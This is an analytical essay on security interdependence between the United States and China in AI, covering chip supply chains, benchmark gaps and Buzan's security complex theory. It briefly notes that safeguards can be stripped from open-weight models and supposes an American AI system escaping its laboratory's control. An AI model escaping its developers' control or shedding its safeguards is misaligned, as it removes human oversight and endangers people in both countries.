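# Security interdependence between the United States and China in artificial intelligence

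## What the United States and China compete over in AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Both governments back their own industries, restrict what the other country may buy, and treat the other's progress in AI as a national security issue. The two industries still depend on each other, because Chinese developers train models on American chips and American companies run Chinese models.

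Most of the competition concerns frontier models, meaning the AI models that are among the most capable in existence at a given time.

### What a frontier model is made from

A model consists of numbers, sometimes trillions of them, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. A developer feeds the model text, computer code and other data, and the model predicts what comes next. A program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

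Training and inference both use computing power, known as compute. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. A frontier developer needs chips, buildings, power, data and people with the rare skill of managing very large training runs. It need not own the chips, because remote access lets it use chips elsewhere, often in another country, over a network.

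A model's weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access. The leading Chinese developers mostly release theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that publishing the weights lets users keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work. But the developer permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

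Developers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies try to block the practice, and how much it has contributed to Chinese progress is disputed.

Governments usually keep technology from a rival through export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. They work better on goods that pass through a port, such as chips, than on downloaded files, AI models' answers or rented computing time.

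### Who supplies which input

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the finest patterns require. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the very fast memory that is stacked beside the processor. American companies supply much of the design software and many of the other factory tools. The US government can therefore shut China out of much of this supply chain, but it needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

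China is strong in other parts of the supply chain. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and parts of chip-making equipment. It also makes a large share of the electronics and electrical equipment used in data centres, and it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

China also has its own chip industry. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the main domestic manufacturer. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the official view. Analysts quoted in the article argue that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips already handle many inference tasks, and SMIC reports monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. The wafer count covers every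 kind of chip, so it is weak evidence about AI. One analyst concedes that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and that the lead of the top US models "could persist for quite some time", which is more telling because it appears in a state newspaper.

The American lead in compute is difficult to measure because Chinese firms rent part of their capacity abroad and smuggling goes unreported. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. The ratio peaks at about seven to one in 2027 if Washington bargains with Beijing over access, and doubles from six to twelve that year if Washington enforces its controls strictly. These projections suggest an American advantage of very roughly six to one at the end of 2026.

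### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap between Chinese and US models in months. They take the best Chinese model, find the earlier US model with about the same score, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

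US government tests give similar estimates. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.2 came out. In April CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. CAISI calculates a single score for each model from the tasks the model solves and fails. A 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would rise to about 91%.

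Even when analysts agree on models' scores, the number of months by which China trails the United States is imprecise. Scores jump as new models are released, and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to measure the gap: count from the release of the US model that scores just below the Chinese one, count from the release of the one that scores just above, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure between them. If a Chinese model released in June scores between US models released the previous December and February, it is six months behind by the first method and four by the second.

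Other measures, expressed in percent, make the gap look far smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index, published in April. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, again the lowest on record. Stanford's April figure was already lower than both of these later "record lows", so the three figures cannot all be on the same scale.

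Percentage gaps also shrink when a test is too easy to separate the leading models, as the scores CAISI published for GLM-5.2 show. Mythos Preview, in the last column, is a model Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
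| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The Chinese model nearly matched the American models in mathematics but scored only about half as high on PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private. Private tests matter because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or train on them by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

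A change in testing had a similar effect in October 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it rests on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. The new index also gives more weight to long scientific and coding tasks, so the use of private material cannot account for all of the increase. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on one of the nine tests, which measures work in a computer terminal.

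Its predecessor, Kimi K3, received two very different assessments in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena ranked it above the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Both results can be right, because a model can be excellent at a common commercial task and well behind on a rarer one that governments care about more.

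The lag has been getting shorter in hacking. UK AISI measured it at four to seven months for the open-weight models of mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made that April. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House panel on the Chinese Communist Party, relays an American developer's finding that by September Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committees conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in this field. Their dates give a lag of five months, which is not much of a change, and the finding comes from a competitor. The stakes have changed, however, because an ability that one company had judged too dangerous to release was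 now free to download.

Most 2026 estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, and the lag is probably longer on hard private tests. The gap may now be growing. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, and a new US licensing rule on overseas computing could push the launch into 2027. All these estimates count from public release, but a laboratory may hold a stronger model for months before outsiders can test it.

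China leads in open-weight models. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) found no Western open model as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. But open-weight models are still a second tier. In October, the best ones available to download scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model. For many buyers the second tier is good enough, and it is cheaper. One long run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

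### Who builds the models, and for whom

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers that matter most here are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the technology group Alibaba. These firms can be small relative to their reputation. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in 2019. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, though investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026.

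The companies involved have shareholders and customers, and often want different things from their governments. Two of the most important American firms disagree about chip controls. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic as pressing for tighter controls while the US lead in compute lasts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American hardware. Nvidia also earns money from the sales that these controls would restrict. Companies that use AI models have their own interests too. The House Homeland Security Committee questioned Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash in its inquiry into American firms' use of Chinese models, and found that firms adopt the models because of their price, customisation and near-frontier performance.

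Beijing's aims also conflict with those of its companies. It wants the country to stop relying on American chips, while its developers want the best chips they can get. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing, The Business Times reports. Beijing's own aims for open-weight models may also conflict. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Chinese firms are less independent of the state than Anthropic or Nvidia, since state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help cover their losses. Still, neither government builds the most advanced AI itself, and each has to work through companies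 that may resist or go around it.

### Rivalry, race or mutual threat

Much of this competition is ordinary commercial rivalry, in which firms undercut each other and win each other's customers. If it were only commercial, a six-month lag would matter about as much as it does between two phone makers.

A six-month lead would matter much more if being first brought an extra advantage. Recursive self-improvement might provide one. This is the use of AI to build better AI, in its full form without human help. Rhodium Group considers it the fundamental question whether the full form would give the front-runner a decisive lead or work gradually over time. If it would give a decisive lead, being six months ahead could settle the contest, and each side has reason to hurry and to hinder the other.

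The United States and China may also be a danger to each other, whichever is ahead. Someone could strip the safeguards from a Chinese model that trails the frontier and still use it to break into an American network, and an American system that escapes its laboratory's control could do damage in China. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both governments had voiced concern about such risks while the technology gap between them continued to close. It is unclear whether the relationship is a commercial rivalry, a race for a prize or a mutual threat, and whether either country could deal with a mutual threat alone.

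## Security complex theory and whether the two AI powers form one

In international relations, a security complex is a group of states whose security problems are so interlinked that nobody can understand or resolve them separately. Barry Buzan introduced security complex theory in *People, States and Fear* (1983), revised it with Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in *Security* (1998), and developed it most fully with Wæver in *Regions and Powers* (2003). If the United States and China form a security complex in AI, neither can make itself safe on its own, however far ahead it gets, whereas the winner of a plain race could stop worrying about the loser.

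### From shared threats to interlinked securitisation

The definition of a security complex has changed since 1983, which affects whether AI qualifies. *Interaction of Factors Constructing Regional Security Complexes* (Andzans, 2013) compares the versions. In the original, the main security concerns of several states are linked so closely that an analyst cannot realistically consider one state's security without the others'. The links could be geographical, political, strategic, historical, economic or cultural. *The Emerging Regional Architecture of World Politics* (Acharya, 2007) points out that Buzan at first applied the idea only to intense rivalries, such as those between India and Pakistan or the two Koreas.

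The 1998 version of the theory links the members of a complex through the way people declare threats, where the earlier version linked them through the threats themselves. It rests on securitisation, in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and wins acceptance for exceptional measures against it. Desecuritisation returns the issue to ordinary politics. Buzan (2012) restates the idea that the securitisations of a complex's members depend on one another so heavily that their security problems "cannot reasonably be analyzed or resolved apart from one another".

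In *Beyond Rivalry*, a doctoral thesis on China and Japan that Buzan supervised, Cui (2007) illustrates securitisation with a foreign tank crossing a border. The tank may belong to an invader or a peacekeeping force, and only the relationship between the countries makes it hostile. Someone (the securitising actor) has to call it a threat to something worth protecting (the referent object), and an audience has to agree. Until the audience agrees, the claim is only a securitising move. Cui notes that every state in the region may treat a North Korean missile test as such a move, yet China and Japan have responded to the tests very differently.

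The same reasoning applies to the processors that train AI models. They were ordinary commercial goods until officials in Washington persuaded enough people that China must not have the most advanced ones. An export ban is the kind of exceptional measure the theory describes.

Two changes of wording in the 1998 definition matter for AI. It replaces "states" with "units", so a complex can include companies and other bodies, which suits a technology built by private firms. It also adds the word "resolved", which sets a harder test. Almost any analyst would accept that American AI policy cannot be understood without looking at China, but it takes much more to show that the United States cannot solve its AI security problems without China.

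Andzans complains that Buzan and his co-authors kept most of the old links when they added securitisation, without settling how much each counts. The chip trade already joins the two countries in AI if material dependence is enough, but if only securitisation counts, the trade matters once somebody has persuaded an audience that it is dangerous.

### The parts of a complex

The boundary of a security complex lies where security ties become thin. Cui excludes Russia from Northeast Asia for this reason, although other analysts include it. The structure inside the boundary is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above the states. Polarity is the number of major powers, and Cui counts two in Northeast Asia, China and Japan. Patterns of amity and enmity are the friendships and hostilities between states, often for reasons that go back generations. The theory treats enmity as largely independent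 of power, so analysts cannot predict how hostile two states will be from their strength alone.

Security complexes fall on a scale according to how hostile their members are to each other. In a conflict formation, fear and rivalry tie the members together. In a security regime, they still regard each other as possible threats but have made arrangements to reduce the danger. In a security community, they no longer expect or prepare to fight each other. A complex can move along this scale, merge with a neighbouring complex, or split in two.

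Outside powers can also enter a security complex through penetration, in which they ally with states inside it and so join their quarrels. Overlay is the extreme case, in which outsiders dominate a region so thoroughly that its own pattern of security relations stops operating, as happened under colonial rule and in Cold War Europe. In *Conclusions*, their chapter on Asia's future, Buzan and Wæver (2003) ruled out overlay in Asia, apart from existing American commitments in Japan and South Korea. They thought that no outside state, "not even the USA", could still dominate the region.

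Security complex theory assumes that most threats travel more easily over short distances than over long ones, so most states worry mainly about their neighbours, and security ties cluster into regions. A few powers can threaten distant countries, and the theory puts them on a separate, global level. In *Security complexes*, the theoretical chapter of *Regions and Powers*, Buzan and Wæver (2003) sum up the resulting world as "1 + 4 + regions". According to Acharya, the one is the United States, the four are the European Union, Japan, China and Russia, and below them are eleven regional complexes.

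China is therefore both a global power and a member of the East Asian complex. The United States is also a global power, but its region is North America, and it enters East Asia from outside. By 2012 Buzan thought that reactions to China's rise had joined East and South Asia into a "weak but definite Asian supercomplex", meaning a set of complexes that one or more great powers tie together. He still calls the United States an intervening external power within this supercomplex.

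### Where the AI relationship fits and where it strains

The relationship between the United States and China in AI easily meets the theory's criteria of anarchy and polarity. No higher authority governs the two countries in AI, and they lead the field. How equal they are depends on the measure, but the theory does not require equality. India has long been more powerful than Pakistan, and the two are still the standard example of a security complex.

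Enmity over AI fits the theory less neatly. If each government fears the other's AI, the relationship is a conflict formation. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, a first arrangement on AI of the kind found in a security regime. But the theory expects patterns of enmity to last, and hostility over AI is too recent to show whether it will. That hostility also draws on older disputes over Taiwan, trade and military power, and nobody knows how much of it would remain if those eased.

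It is harder to decide which states belong to the complex. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could all be counted as members, because the United States cannot keep advanced chips from China without their help. Yet Acharya describes the complexes in *Regions and Powers* as mutually exclusive, so a state cannot belong to two at once, and the Netherlands already belongs to Europe's complex and the United States to North America's. An analyst could leave out the Netherlands, as Cui left out Russia, by arguing that it restricts sales to China mainly because Washington asks it to. That would still leave the United States in two complexes, because an AI complex would have to include it.

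The concept of penetration does not fit the relationship between the United States and China in AI. An outside power that penetrates a region takes sides in quarrels the local states would have anyway. Israel and Syria, for example, remained enemies after the Cold War ended and their superpower backers lost interest in the contest. The dispute over Taiwan and the rivalry between China and Japan would likewise remain if the United States withdrew from East Asia. If it withdrew from AI, however, China would have no close rival left, in the region or elsewhere. Buzan has argued that regional structure matters at least as much as the global level for East Asia's security, but for AI the global level seems to matter far more.

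The premise about distance holds for only some parts of AI. Chips pass through ports, and data centres stand on a state's territory and use its electricity, although renting them from abroad makes their location matter less. But someone in Ohio can download a Chinese open-weight model as easily as someone in Seoul can, and distance does not slow an attack over a network.

A defender of the theory can fairly reply that distance was never supposed to limit every state. The Soviet Union could threaten the United States with missiles from the other side of the world, and the AI rivalry can likewise be placed on the global level. But most of the theory's detailed tools describe regions, and on the global level it mainly offers a count of powers, so placing the rivalry there removes much of the reason for using the theory.

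The theory also assumes that only very powerful states can threaten distant countries. But Z.ai, a small company, has released an open-weight model that is comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, according to an American developer. If small companies can give such abilities to anyone with enough hardware, dividing the world into global powers and regional neighbours no longer shows where threats come from. This seems a more serious problem for the theory than the distance between the United States and China.

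Whether the United States and China form a security complex in AI depends on which definition one applies. The 1998 definition has no geographical requirement, so the two countries could satisfy it if each one's securitisation feeds the other's and neither can resolve its problems alone. *Regions and Powers*, as Cui quotes it, adds that complexes take the form of "subglobal, geographically coherent patterns of security interdependence". Two global powers on opposite sides of an ocean do not fit that description. Acharya objects that beneath the book's language of social construction, "geography and geopolitics still rule". AI supports this objection, because the geographical requirement excludes a relationship that the rest of the theory describes fairly well.

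### Taiwan as territory and as chip factory

Taiwan is relevant to both the regional theory and the AI rivalry because it is the subject of a territorial dispute much older than modern AI and is also home to TSMC and its chip factories.

Cui's account stops at the end of 2005 and treats Taiwan purely as a political and territorial problem. During the crisis of 1995 and 1996, China tested missiles near the island around the time of its presidential election, and the United States sent aircraft carriers. In 1999 President Lee Teng-hui called relations with the mainland "state-to-state", and Beijing threatened to use force if Taiwan declared independence. The referent object that Taipei sought to protect also changed, from its claim to be the rightful government of all China to a distinct Taiwanese identity. AI chips played no part in the dispute in this period, and the regional theory explains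 it well as a territorial quarrel between neighbours with a history of enmity, in which an outside power sent ships.

Chip fabrication has changed the American position since 1996, when the United States was supporting one side of a local dispute. Its AI companies now depend on factories inside the region, and a blockade or war would harm them directly. Penetration describes an outsider's influence on a region, but here the outsider also depends on the region. Distance matters again as well, because training a model in Texas requires chips from factories within range of missiles on the Chinese mainland.

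China's incentives are mixed. Its developers also use chips made by TSMC, whose factories depend on Dutch and American suppliers, so capturing them would not secure a supply of chips. Still, a Chinese government that expected to lose the AI race badly might see some advantage in a war that cut off both sides' chips. This is speculation about motives, but the possibility did not exist in 1996.

Taiwan is good evidence that nobody can analyse the AI rivalry without considering East Asian security, but weaker evidence that the United States and China form an AI complex of their own. If TSMC moved its most advanced production elsewhere, this link between AI and the island would fade, but the territorial dispute and the danger from models that anyone can copy would remain. The Taiwanese also have some influence over whether that production moves. Acharya argues that Buzan and Wæver pay too much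 attention to what great powers do to regions and too little to how regions respond. Taiwan's government, which may want the best factories to stay at home, is an example of a regional actor whose response matters.

### Attempts to loosen the tie to geography

One way to remove the problem of double membership is to draw separate complexes for each sector. The 1998 book extended the study of security beyond military force to political, economic, societal and environmental questions, and Cui examines East Asia through several of these sectors. An AI complex could then contain the United States, China and perhaps the main chip suppliers, while the regional complexes stayed as they were. But AI is not obviously a sector, since it affects weapons, hacking, trade and jobs at once. Mapping by sector would also separate the chip question from the territorial question in Taiwan, although the difficulty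 there lies in how the two are connected.

The distance problem is clearest in cyberspace. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists cyberattacks, climate change and AI among the dangers to which scholars have extended securitisation. That extension covers how people declare threats, but extending the regional half of the theory would require replacing distance with another measure of closeness.

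Connections through software use, hardware supply and network access are the obvious measure of closeness between countries in AI, but they don't single out any particular group, because networks connect nearly every country to every other. The United States and China are close by this measure, since each country's AI industry uses the other's products.

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein, whose work Acharya reviews alongside *Regions and Powers*, defines regions more loosely. He considers them porous because technology, companies and private organisations constantly cross their borders, which suits AI better than a view of regions as sealed. But in his scheme American power shapes every region, with Germany and Japan as its main supporters, and China has no obvious place as a near-equal of the United States.

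Buzan and Wæver proposed their own solution in 2009, macrosecuritisation, which is securitisation on a scale above single states. Many smaller conflicts become subordinate to one very large threat. The Cold War is the standard example, since governments on every continent came to treat local quarrels as part of a struggle between communism and its opponents. Macrosecuritisation needs no shared border, so it avoids the problem of distance.

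Applied to AI, the theory allows the overarching threat to be either the rival power or AI itself. If it is the rival power, the competition over chips, models and Taiwan becomes part of a new Cold War. If it is AI, the referent object (what needs protecting) is humanity, and the two countries share a problem. The same facts can support either view. If an American AI system escaped its developer's control, Beijing might see it as an American threat or as a danger that Chinese laboratories could equally well have produced.

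Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for these patterns in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations, CNN and the New York Times. They labelled passages by theme and counted how often themes appeared together. The technical organisations tended to present AI as a threat to humanity, while government texts were divided between naming an adversary and managing a risk. Militarisation appeared with an adversary 18 times and never with catastrophe. Control appeared with catastrophe 41 times and with an adversary 13 times. The counts are small and "control" can mean several things, but they suggest that Americans often discuss military rivalry and catastrophe separately. The study includes no Chinese texts, so it cannot show whether the two countries' securitisations feed each other, which is what a complex requires.

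Nathan Sears has studied why great powers so often fail to securitise threats to all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see rivalry as the obstacle in AI, because competition between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires. Two governments might agree that an uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone. But if each sees the other's lead as the more immediate danger, it will keep its research secret and rush its development, both of which make the shared danger worse.

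Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather have governments manage AI through ordinary regulation than securitise it at any level. According to Cui, Wæver similarly thinks security should be minimised, because whoever invokes it claims the right to use any means necessary. On that view, a macrosecuritisation of AI could do harm even if it succeeded, since a government could cite a threat to humanity to justify almost anything.

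### Buzan's account of why states arm

Buzan also developed an account of military competition that does not depend on regions. *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) applies it to the United States and China. Buzan thought it normal for states to keep improving their weapons when technology advances and no higher authority protects them. He called this behaviour the arms dynamic. It ranges from maintaining the military status quo, through arms competition, to an arms race, an intense rivalry that could lead to war.

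Buzan used three models to explain what drives the arms dynamic, and he meant them to work together. In the action-reaction model, a state arms because a rival does, and the analyst looks at the size and speed of each response and how aware each side is of the effect. In the domestic structure model, the pressure comes from research establishments, weapons makers and politicians within the state who have built careers and budgets around new weapons. The third model, the technological imperative, is the background to both. Civilian and military technology advance together, so a state that stands still falls behind even if nobody is threatening it.

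Shkurti Özdemir adds private companies to the domestic structure model, which Buzan built around the state and its arms industry. The change is clearly needed for AI, because companies build the frontier models and armed forces are among their customers. Shkurti Özdemir concludes that the two countries are in an arms competition but not yet an arms race, because neither wants a direct war, at least in the short term. In the book's account, the technological imperative is the main driver of the competition.

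Whether the rivalry counts as an arms race depends heavily on the definition. If a "race" must be likely to end in war, there will be few between nuclear powers, however fast they arm. The book's introduction is also less careful than its conclusion, since it presents the current competition as an arms race. The introduction's spending figures do support giving less weight to action and reaction. Chinese defence spending rose by 110 percent between 2008 and 2022 while American spending fell by 14 percent, although the United States started from a far higher level and was winding down two wars.

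If the technological imperative is the main driver, the case for a security complex is weaker, because a country that would build military AI whatever its rival did is less tightly bound to that rival than one that builds in response. But the two explanations are hard to separate in practice. Insight Turkey's review, *Artificial Intelligence “Arms Dynamics”*, describes the driver as a fear of technological lag, and a country can lag only in relation to others. Separating the explanations would require knowing whether Washington would slow down if China did, which is impossible to tell from the spending figures.

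The review praises the addition of private companies but calls for more discussion of whether Cold War models suit a technology that is also part of civilian infrastructure and data markets. The criticism is fair because the book is about military uses of AI, and an open-weight model that criminals download is a security problem even though no army has deployed it.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

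Critics can object that security complex theory supplies labels but no forecasts. In the *Conclusions* to the theoretical part of their book, Buzan and Wæver (2003) reply that "theory" has two meanings. Many Europeans use it for a rigorous set of connected concepts that organises a field and structures the questions people ask about it, while Americans often insist on testable causal hypotheses. Buzan and Wæver say their theory clearly meets the European standard. In the chapter that sets out the theory, they also claim that it can "up to a point anticipate and explain" developments within a region.

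The record in Asia supports the modest version of that claim. In 2003 Buzan and Wæver thought that an Asian supercomplex might be emerging, and in 2012 Buzan found that it had arrived, though he was assessing his own earlier work. The theory could describe security relations in the region, but it did not predict how they would change. Cui used it to conclude in 2007 that East Asia had reached at least the lower or middle stages of a security regime. Five years later Buzan wrote that China had taken a harder line since 2008 and that other states were balancing against it.

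Security complex theory sets a standard that the United States and China could fail to meet. If Beijing would pursue the same AI policy whatever Washington did, and Washington could remove the dangers it worries about by acting alone, then the two do not form a security complex in AI, even if their officials often mention each other. The theory does not forecast the course of their AI rivalry.

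## How far each government treats the other's AI as a threat

American officials call China's AI a danger far more openly than Chinese officials do American AI. But strong language alone doesn't show that a government sees the other's AI as a security threat and not just as tough competition. Officials would have to claim that the rival's AI endangers their country's survival and use that claim to justify exceptional measures. Their planning would also have to respond to the rival's moves, which is the most important condition for a security complex.

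### The American record

American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles quickly took notice, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress, was warning that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. It wanted "choke points" to hold back Chinese progress, according to Bartley's *China’s AI Development Trajectory* (2025).

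In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. This is the clearest exceptional measure on either side, since Washington acted alone and applied its rules to companies outside the United States. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the policymakers behind the restrictions worried at first about anyone misusing advanced AI. They later worried about China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

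The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, went further in 2024. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This recommendation is strong evidence of the commissioners' views but much weaker evidence of the government's, since the government was free to ignore it.

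Elected politicians of both American parties treat AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, where he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. It also quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Most of these statements are about winning, and few claim that the country's survival is at stake.

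The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and its first line announces a race for global dominance. But David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is as much a commercial goal as a military one. The administration also let sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China resume, over the objections of national security specialists, and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. Sacks would reply, much like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that it is better to keep China on American chips. Either way, officials seem unlikely to have allowed the H200 sales if they thought China's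 AI might destroy the United States.

In 2026, American officials sounded more confident than fearful. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Transformer reports that around the same time, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

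### The Chinese record

Some Americans read China's 2017 AI plan as a bid for supremacy, and parts of it gave them some reason to. In the plan, the State Council called AI a "major strategic opportunity", sought a "first-mover advantage" and ordered closer integration of civilian and military work on AI.

Later plans are much more modest. The "AI Plus" policy, the government's main programme for AI, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change, and Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The current five-year plan, published in March 2026, has a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Published plans would be unlikely to reveal a secret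 programme, but a state-led attempt to build AGI would require the government to gather the country's scarce compute in one place, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so.

Official Chinese writing on AI security tends to describe dangers without blaming anyone for them. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), cites the People's Daily report of the meeting, whose headline began with self-reliance. Chinese officials criticize American policy more bluntly than American AI. According to He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, they use the phrase "cold war mentality" to attack restrictions on Chinese firms' access to technology, supply chains and investment.

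At least one Chinese security measure is aimed directly at the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told leading figures in AI to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing was presumably worried about losing people and secrets, rather than about what American models can do.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, examined official statements on AI and found that the central government was presenting it as a security issue to mobilise a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness and the regime's own security encouraged this, as did rivalry with other great powers. Zeng also warned that the approach could backfire by turning China's AI industry inward. These findings predate the American chip controls of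 2022.

Bartley gives American pressure a larger role. The article is a short commentary that draws on policy documents and other scholars' work, without a formal method. It says local governments used to compete to build AI industries, often putting growth ahead of Beijing's security aims. The official target for chips was 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put the actual figure at 30 percent. American restrictions then convinced central planners that subsidies and local initiative would not be enough, and since 2022 Beijing has taken firmer control. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries.

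If Bartley is right, Chinese planning responds to American moves, which is the evidence needed to show that the two countries form a security complex. But the two government documents Bartley uses to illustrate the shift date from July 2021 and August 2022, before the October 2022 controls. They could have been responses to earlier American restrictions, or to waste that Beijing would have wanted to stop anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) dates the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science policy to 2012, a decade before those controls. American pressure probably strengthened an existing tendency.

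### Counting words in official texts

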